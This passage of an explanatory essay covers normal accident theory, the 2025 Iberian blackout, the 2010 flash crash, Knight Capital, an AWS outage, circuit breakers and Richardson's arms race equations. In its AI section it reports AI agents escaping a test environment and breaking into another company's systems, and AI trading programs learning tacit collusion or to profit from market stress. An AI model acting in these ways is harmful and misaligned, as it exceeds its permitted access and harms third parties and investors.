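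Their better objection is that Perrow rates whole industries when he should rate individual designs. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a plant, so two reactors can use the same nuclear reaction and have very different amounts of slack. Perrow reports that Canada's reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though much less efficient.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

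Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and other researchers were more optimistic. They studied organizations that did hazardous work with few serious accidents, including two American aircraft carriers and the U.S. air traffic control system, and called them high-reliability organizations. They looked for what these organizations had in common and found that their members were technically expert, worried constantly about failure, reported small problems and, in a crisis, deferred to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Weick argued that a strong shared culture lets an organization be centralized and decentralized at once, which Perrow doubted was possible.

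Roberts's proposed definition of a high reliability organization is very generous. An organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any surviving organization would pass, since a hazardous activity could in principle fail every second. They add that landing on an aircraft carrier has a fairly high accident rate.

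More importantly, they deny that these systems are tightly coupled or interactively complex. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that hardly interact and limits how aircraft pass from one to the next. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it matters. The carriers had similar slack when the researchers observed them, because it was peacetime and a captain could delay flights in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is nearly the opposite of Perrow's definition of complexity. The safety of carriers and air traffic control is therefore weak evidence against his claim about complex, tightly coupled systems, but it does show that designers can keep some dangerous work from being both complex and tightly coupled.

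Evidence that the recommended habits prevent harm is also thin. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and compared their practices with their rates of serious patient harm. The overall high-reliability score had no significant association with harm, but hospitals with better safety culture scores had less harm. This is modest evidence that culture prevents harm, because the study tested several scores on few hospitals, and having less harm may itself make a good culture easier to maintain.

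### Do safety devices make things worse?

Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Before *Challenger*'s last flight in 1986, managers relied on a second rubber seal in the booster rocket to hold if the first one failed, but cold weather affected both.

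However, redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and according to Leveson and colleagues it is among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can leave a system fewer ways to fail by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary connections, or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

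This is the most damaging criticism of the theory, because it means that accidents are not inevitable just because safety devices add complexity. It does not show that simpler designs are always available without unacceptable drawbacks, and the critics are not quite consistent about this. In 2011, Dulac and colleagues wrote that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. In 2009, three of the same researchers and a colleague had written that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Perrow also lists complete redesign as an alternative to abandonment. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much efficiency people would have to give up, and whether they would agree to it.

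### Sagan's test on nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the accidents and near misses of the American nuclear forces. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since those forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan looked for incidents missing from the public record, including several from the Cuban missile crisis.

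One false alarm began around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it rang the bell that signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. Their aircraft were already moving when an officer stopped them by driving toward them and flashing his headlights.

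The incident fits Perrow's theory well. A device meant to protect the bases interacted with a wiring fault that nobody had noticed, and the pilots had only minutes to understand what was happening. The incident had no feedback loop, and it ended harmlessly because an officer found out in time and improvised. Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can take Sagan's whole collection as proof either of how lucky the United States was or of how well its defenses worked.

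Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better, Perrow reports. One reason was that the organizations often failed to learn from their accidents. Groups within them protected their own interests, and lessons got lost or did harm. Hopkins objects that adding group interests and power to the theory replaces it with a different one. He seems right, because an organization that hides its mistakes will have more accidents whether its equipment is complex or simple. Sagan's evidence counts strongly against the optimists, but it is weaker evidence that complexity and coupling caused the accidents.

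Few researchers have tested the theory with numbers. Seventeen years after Perrow's book, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) still noted how rare such tests were. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were significantly related to its reliability (p = 0.01). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one this strong about once in a hundred times. Wolf treats resources as a factor in coupling, because an organization with more of them has more slack, so the finding supports Perrow's idea that slack matters. But owners can decide to spend more on a refinery, so the finding fits poorly with the claim that accidents are inevitable. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related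 computer systems*, was still looking for a usable measure of complexity.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The failure combined a system accident with a clear self-reinforcing process. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, which was everything the two grids were supplying. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026.

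The feedback worked through voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish power plants were holding the voltage down that day by absorbing reactive power. They also had relays that disconnected them if the voltage rose too high. Whenever a relay disconnected a plant, the grid absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose further and other plants came closer to their own limits.

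The trouble started half an hour earlier with two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also pushed the voltage up, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. When the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They could switch the reactors back on only by hand.

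Shortly after 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting the cut removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. The first large disconnection, near Granada, removed another 165 MVAr. The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a slide summary of the panel's findings, and from Power Magazine.

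| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
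| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The second large disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about one second later. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

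Several details fit Perrow's description closely. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal limit of 420. The relays often measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where grid operators could not see it. Grid operators also had little information about rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose. After eleven months, the panel still could not establish why most of the disconnected plants had tripped, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

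Safety measures contributed to the collapse. The relays protected individual plants by disconnecting them, but these disconnections brought down the grid. At least ten of them broke the applicable rules, in some cases because the owners had set the relays to act too early. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage, and in Albustami and Taha's simulations of other grids, it was one of the events that started a cascade.

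### Was the blackout inevitable?

The companies involved gave opposite answers, each favoring its own side. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed accumulated circumstances that far exceeded the usual safety criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single element. The power companies' association commissioned a report, which concluded that the operator had left the system with only 60 percent of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power, according to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025).

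The panel's work suggests that people could have prevented the blackout, though it does not assign liability. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. ENTSO-E describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable". They include switching shunt reactors automatically and making wind and solar plants respond to the voltage. In the worst cascades that Albustami and Taha simulated on three test grids, the second remedy reduced the number of plants that disconnected from 11 to 2, from 4 to 0 and from 17 to 1.

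*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research center UKERC, reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. It concludes that conditions that day were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. Albustami and Taha argue that nobody could have predicted the exact path from the oscillations to the collapse, but that the mechanism and the weaknesses that allowed it were visible in advance. The same is true of Three Mile Island. People usually need to know only the mechanism to prevent an accident.

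A defender of Perrow could answer that the theory predicts only that some unforeseen combination of failures will bring down a grid, not which one, and that another may do so after Spain has fixed its voltage control. The operators' treatment of the oscillations is a small example of a remedy that caused a new problem. UKERC quotes an estimate of one or two major power outages somewhere in the world each year, despite a century of experience. In that sense, blackouts may well be normal. But the theory is hard to test if its defenders can answer every preventable accident by predicting another, and it gives no reason to think that the rate of outages cannot fall.

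The blackout also shows that Perrow's advice to abandon a system depends heavily on how much harm the system can do. Power came back within about 16 hours, and hardly anyone would give up electricity to avoid such blackouts. Perrow's chart places power grids on the linear side, which looks doubtful after an accident in which measures to damp oscillations, rooftop panels and hidden relays all interacted. The Spanish operators had no control for about the last half minute, but in the months and years before, the companies and regulators had the means to prevent the collapse and had not yet used them.

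### Applying the theory to AI

Perrow's encyclopedia entry listed software failures among the newer risks. The most direct recent application to AI uses a related idea, the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest.

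Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They name four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational divisions that keep safety information from decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, taken together. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. They also argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests of the next one.

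This account differs from Perrow's theory more than it might seem. Perrow describes a pure system accident as one in which nobody does anything seriously wrong and there is no pressure to produce. Barkett and colleagues put that pressure at the center of their explanation and reinterpret Three Mile Island as the result of informal workarounds that had become standard practice. If they are right, stronger institutions could prevent such accidents, which is closer to Hopkins's view than to Perrow's.

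They also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment by combining several security flaws and broke into another company's production systems. As in a normal accident, several weaknesses mattered only in combination. But Perrow expected normal accidents to be rare because independent failures have to coincide by chance, and that reason does not apply to an agent that searches for weaknesses and uses them together.

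Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented historical disasters, which can show how drift leads to disaster but, as they acknowledge, not how often. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations. Investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. Many organizations work under commercial pressure and grow confident from past success, yet have no catastrophe.

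Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and revised safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the companies' published policies with the dates of other events. Policy changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, whereas under drift they should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive.

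## Automated systems that react to one another

The relays that brought down the Iberian grid each reacted to a voltage that other relays had helped to raise. Programs that set prices, trade shares or resend failed requests can form the same kind of loop, often because different companies wrote them and nobody tested them together.

### The $23 million book

A simple loop of this kind ran on Amazon in 2011. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new one. The next day, both prices had risen to about $2.8 million.

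Eisen watched the page for a week and worked out the rules. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, just low enough to be cheaper. Some hours later, the rival raised its price to 1.270589 times that new price. Eisen suspects that the rival, which had very many good customer ratings, did not own the book and charged enough to cover buying the other seller's copy if it received an order.

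Both rules make sense separately. Together they multiply the price in each round by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after n rounds a book that started at price P costs

P · 1.268ⁿ

At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days. A $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than two months. The factor 1.268 corresponds to G · h in the howling microphone example, and the prices grow only because it is greater than 1. If the more expensive seller had asked for 0.1 percent more than its rival, the factor would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen.

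Neither program had what Eisen calls a sanity check. A price cap of $1,000 would have stopped the climb from $100 in the tenth round. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, and the next day the cheaper seller's copy dropped to $106.23. The rival's copy soon dropped to $134.97, still 1.27059 times the other price. The rival's rule was therefore apparently still running, and one seller had been able to end the climb alone.

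Either seller could have intervened on any day for weeks, because a process that doubles every three days is slow enough for anyone watching to stop. This one was also harmless, since nobody had to buy the book. In financial markets, such processes are harder to stop and can do more harm, because programs react within milliseconds and other people's trades go through at whatever price the programs produce.

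### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, investors were already nervous about Europe. To protect its stock portfolio against a further fall in prices, the American mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The program targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling.

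The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed. Their findings, which the CFTC published in September 2010 as part of its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, give this sequence, in Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sell program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls, faster and faster toward the end |
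| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain; the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
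| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold little at any time. They bought some of the contracts that Waddell & Reed was selling and soon sold them on, largely to one another. The staff report compares this to a game of hot potato. The reselling counted as trading volume, so the sell program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

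That loop was probably too weak to keep itself going. The program sold 9 contracts for every 100 traded, so each contract it sold would have had to cause about 11 contracts of trading to make it sell another. A loop involving the buyers looks more important. As the price fell, traders withdrew their offers to buy, so the next sale pushed the price down further, which drove away more buyers. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

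Individual stocks had their own feedback loop, because many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a stock falls to a certain price. Each forced sale could push the price low enough to trigger the next order. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an account in which shares of the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

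### The dispute over the cause

The day after the staff report came out, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the sell program made up less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it did more than half of its selling while the market was rising. CME Group had its reputation to protect, and it also said that its markets had "functioned properly" all day. But the staff report's figures support the second point. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the low, it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, so its selling cannot explain the fall unless the number of willing buyers also changed.

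The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When two fast traders pass the same contract back and forth, each pass adds to total sales but not to the number of contracts the market must absorb, whereas Waddell & Reed's contracts needed new owners. The better comparison is with other traders who were selling to reduce their holdings. The 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that these traders together sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute around the low. Waddell & Reed's program was a very large seller, but it averaged only about 2,600 a minute as prices fell.

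High-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, traded on May 6 roughly as they usually did, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. The researchers had the exchange's records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, for May 6 and the three days before. They classed 16 of the 15,422 accounts active on May 6 as high-frequency traders, and those 16 made almost 29 percent of the trades by volume. In the version of the study later published in the *Journal of Finance*, they reported that the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change during the crash.

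According to the 2014 version of the paper, the fast traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their programs quickly take the last few contracts available at a given price, just before the price moves. On a calm day this speeds up a small price movement by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up buy orders that slower traders need. The journal version omits this conclusion and emphasizes how few contracts the professional intermediaries could hold. The fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the sell program totaled 75,000. They reached saturation, in Stein's terms. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because the account records are confidential and the CFTC later cut off academic access.

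In 2015 the U.S. government accused another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, of "spoofing", which means placing large orders to mislead others, with no intention of completing them. Aldrich and colleagues went through every order in the market, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They consider the staff report's explanation sufficient, but concede that if some programs were watching for such distant orders, they might have reacted to his, and nobody can now rule this out. Almost any of the day's millions of orders might have set off the fall. Maruyama's objection to looking for a "prime mover" applies here, because the shortage of buyers explains more than the identity of the last seller.

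### Knight Capital: speed without feedback

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a much simpler failure. Knight's router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, had 212 small orders to fill. According to the SEC's order against the firm, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold but did not own.

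UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that the router kept sending orders because a defect prevented it from detecting when it had filled one. It did not need any other program to react. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the router ran, and the losses did not have to be self-reinforcing to reach that size. The router lacked negative feedback, in this case a count of completed trades that would have made it stop.

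People also had time to prevent the loss. The SEC found that before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them, perhaps partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. A fixed limit on how much the firm could buy or sell without someone's approval would have contained the loss even if everyone had missed the emails.

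### Failures that outlast their cause

The flash crash lasted 36 minutes. Metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone, can last much longer. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named them in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), and call the loop that keeps a service down the "sustaining effect".

A retry storm is the standard example. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700, and every program that gets no answer in time sends its request once more. A fault stops the service for a few seconds. All the waiting programs try again, so the service now receives 1,400 requests a second, 400 more than it can answer, and a queue builds up. Soon every answer arrives after the program has stopped waiting for it, so every request still counts as failed and is still sent twice.

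At 700 requests a second, the service may therefore work perfectly or help almost nobody, depending on what happened a minute earlier. Bronson and colleagues call a system "vulnerable" when it works normally but a large enough trigger could trap it in overload. This service is vulnerable above 500 requests a second. Below that, it can handle even a doubled load, so it recovers without help. To end the storm, operators have to hold new requests under 500 a second until the queue clears, turning away people the service could normally serve.

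Unlike the price of Eisen's book, a retry storm does not grow without limit. If clients retry each failed request only once, the load can at most double. Even that can prolong an outage if the operators keep looking for a broken part because they don't realize that a loop is keeping the service down.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, had a long outage at its Northern Virginia site on October 19 and 20, 2025. The outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Part of what AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes closely fits the definition of "metastable", though the summary does not use the word.

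Unlucky timing between two copies of the same program triggered the failure. The program updates the internet addresses that other systems use to find DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS runs several copies so that the work continues if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow, and it overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was cleaning up old lists at the same moment, deleted the list that had just been put in place. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB had no address, and the automation could not repair the record. The failure had two features that Perrow described: a backup helped to cause it, and tight coupling immediately spread it to other services.

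Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. This removed the trigger, but customers still could not start new virtual computers on EC2, the AWS service that provides them. The programs that manage EC2 must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring for over two and a half hours. When the database came back, the managing programs tried to renew so many leases at once that leases timed out before the programs could finish setting them up. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, resulting in what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

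The company had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the repair of the original fault, every server had a lease again. Reducing the load had ended the failure, as the theory predicts.

A backlog of network settings then delayed the next stage of the recovery. New virtual computers started before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks alternately classed working equipment as faulty and healthy. The changing results put more load on the checking system and slowed it down, and the delays triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of equipment out of service. As in the Spanish grid, devices meant to isolate faults removed capacity that the system needed. At 9:36 a.m. engineers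 switched off this response, which stopped the connection errors it had been causing.

The outage lasted more than fourteen hours, and the original fault accounted for fewer than three of them. AWS was unusually frank about the missing procedure, even though it had an interest in presenting its engineers as competent. The operators always had the power to stop either loop, but they lost time working out how. AWS has since said it will test recovery from this kind of collapse, limit incoming work according to queue length, and cap how much equipment one failed health check can remove.

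### How circuit breakers work

Limits like these are circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt a process when it crosses a set threshold. They suit fast loops because people decide in advance when to halt the process, so the control delay no longer includes the time they need to think.

The five-second pause in the flash crash came from a CME circuit breaker called stop logic, which is meant for chains of stop-loss orders like those that hit individual stocks. Before completing such orders, the exchange's computer checks whether they would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, which was then roughly half a percent. If so, it puts the market into a "reserve" state (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through. The market then reopens with an auction that sets one price for everybody, as it does each morning.

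The pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are low. CME Group credits it with the recovery, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses in their 2014 version. The timing is striking, since the price began to rise within seconds of the reopening after falling for thirteen minutes. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. During the crash, the public feed of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 fell further and further behind. Just after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed started to label those trades as late. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause may also have been necessary for the recovery without being enough to cause it.

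Pausing trading in one market does not stop it in the others. Accenture fell to one cent more than three minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that regulators at first also suspected the New York Stock Exchange of making the crash worse by slowing trading in some stocks when no other exchange did. The regulators' final report gave this less weight. After the crash, American regulators introduced price bands for individual stocks that apply on every exchange.

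A pause also doesn't help much when people have lasting reasons to sell. Before the stock market opened on August 24, 2015, the E-mini fell by its 5 percent limit and stopped trading for five minutes. The fund that follows the same index then opened 5.2 percent down, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 halted the whole American stock market for 15 minutes on four separate days. A working group set up by the exchanges later concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. On one of those days, March 16, the index still closed 12 percent down. Nobody can say how far it would have fallen without the halt, and most of the evidence on circuit breakers has this same basic weakness.

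### When the limit speeds up the selling

A circuit breaker can create a loop of its own. Suppose selling quickly costs a trader $100 more than selling patiently, while getting stuck in a halt would cost $2,000. Selling quickly is worth it once the chance of a halt exceeds 5 percent. Other traders make the same calculation, and their sales push the price closer to the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

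The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The market reached both limits on January 4, the rule's first day, and again on January 7, when the fall from 5 to 7 percent took only a minute or two after trading resumed. The government suspended the rule that night. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the existence of a limit makes a price more likely to reach it, and this effect grows as the price gets closer to the limit.

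Investors had other reasons to worry that week, so the Chinese episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the falls. But the rule was poorly designed, because the two limits were so close together that anyone who saw the first halt had good reason to sell quickly before the second. The E-mini's stop logic has much less of this problem, because few traders lose much by waiting five seconds. A longer halt gives people more time to think, but also a stronger reason to sell before it starts.

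### AI agents

The programs in these cases followed fairly simple rules. AI agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal, are harder to predict, and companies increasingly let them deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven sources of risk when many agents interact, and cites the flash crash as a precedent. Fears of a "flash war" between automated weapons are based on the same comparison. The comparison is reasonable, but it is only an analogy, and researchers have so far observed few such feedback loops among modern AI agents outside tests.

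Anthropic reported a feedback loop of this kind in the 2025 system card for its Claude Opus 4 model. It connected two copies of the model and let them talk freely, with each copy's reply becoming the other's next prompt. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By thirty turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, sometimes with long strings of emoji or near silence. This looks like a small tendency in the model that grew because each copy built on the other's last message, though Anthropic did not establish the cause. The experiment ended after a fixed number of turns, which served as a simple circuit breaker.

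In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to avoid competing hard and kept their profits high, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. This behavior harms other investors, but it is stable and so would not trigger a price limit. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models instead of human traders. The models copied one another less than people do and relied more on their own information, but they could still be led to herd by instructions that steered them toward maximizing profit. If real markets behaved like this experiment, AI traders might make some panics less likely.

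The Bank of England is more worried. In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, its Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on similar models and so sell at the same time. It also warned that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The report presents both as projections. Learned manipulation would still be a change from 2010, because Waddell & Reed's program could not learn from the crash. A model that trades every day could learn which price moves trigger circuit breakers and how prices behave just before trading halts.

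## Arms races as mutual feedback

Governments buy weapons because their rivals do, much as trading programs sell because other programs are selling. Arms races unfold over years rather than milliseconds, so the people involved have time to think. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing this feedback with equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

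### Richardson's equations

The model describes two countries whose levels of arms are x and y. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each country back, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The last terms, g and h, represent grievances, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

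Arms settle at a stable level if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl), but they can grow without limit if ab < kl. The ratio kl/ab therefore corresponds to G · h in the howling microphone.

Suppose the two countries are identical, start with no arms and have a grievance g of 1. If k is 0.2 and a is 0.3 per year, each country's arms approach g/(a − k), which is 10 units. Swapping the two values makes arms grow without limit, eventually doubling about every seven years.

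| Years since the start | Arms of each country, k = 0.2, a = 0.3 | Arms of each country, k = 0.3, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

After two years, an observer could hardly tell the stable race from the unstable one.

Smith points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. With the values in the first column, if a third identical country joins, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals has a strength of 0.4. This exceeds the fatigue of 0.3, so arms grow without limit.

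Countries can also race without any grievance. Suppose k is 0.3, a is 0.2 and both countries are content, with g at −1. If each has 9 units of arms, both will disarm, but if each has 11, both will arm faster and faster. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, Richardson thought that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was really defensiveness. If both countries do have grievances, even complete disarmament will not last, because each will start to rearm at once.

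Richardson also tried a version of his model in which each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. In this version the race always settles, because a country that has caught up has no reason to react. He thought such rivalry had some effect but rejected it as a full description, since real arms races do keep escalating.

### The fit to European budgets

Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of four powers before the First World War. The lecture notes reprint his figures, which add up as follows, in millions of pounds:

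| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

For simplicity, he assumed that both alliances had the same k and the same a, and added their budgets together. He then compared each year's increase with the average total over that year. The four resulting points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which is his estimate of k − a. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million. Richardson interpreted this as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances, measured by their trade, could just offset. In 1909 they were spending £199 million, slightly above that level, and the excess then doubled about every eleven months.

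Richardson called the fit marvelously good, but it proves very little, because a line has two adjustable numbers and he had only four points. If the line were right, a cut of about 2 percent in 1909 would have turned the arms race into mutual disarmament, which few people would believe on this evidence. The figures also leave out Britain, whose naval race with Germany was the most famous of the period.

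More seriously, adding the budgets together hides the reaction the model describes. Smith explains that spending can also grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as pressure from its arms industry. The separate figures show that French and Russian spending rose by 26 percent from 1909 to 1912 while German and Austrian spending rose by 12 percent, and then the German and Austrian total jumped by 31 percent in one year. Five years of budgets cannot show whether that jump was a late reaction, though it may have been.

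Later researchers had better data but little more success. Smith reports that most reviews find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit such an equation from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

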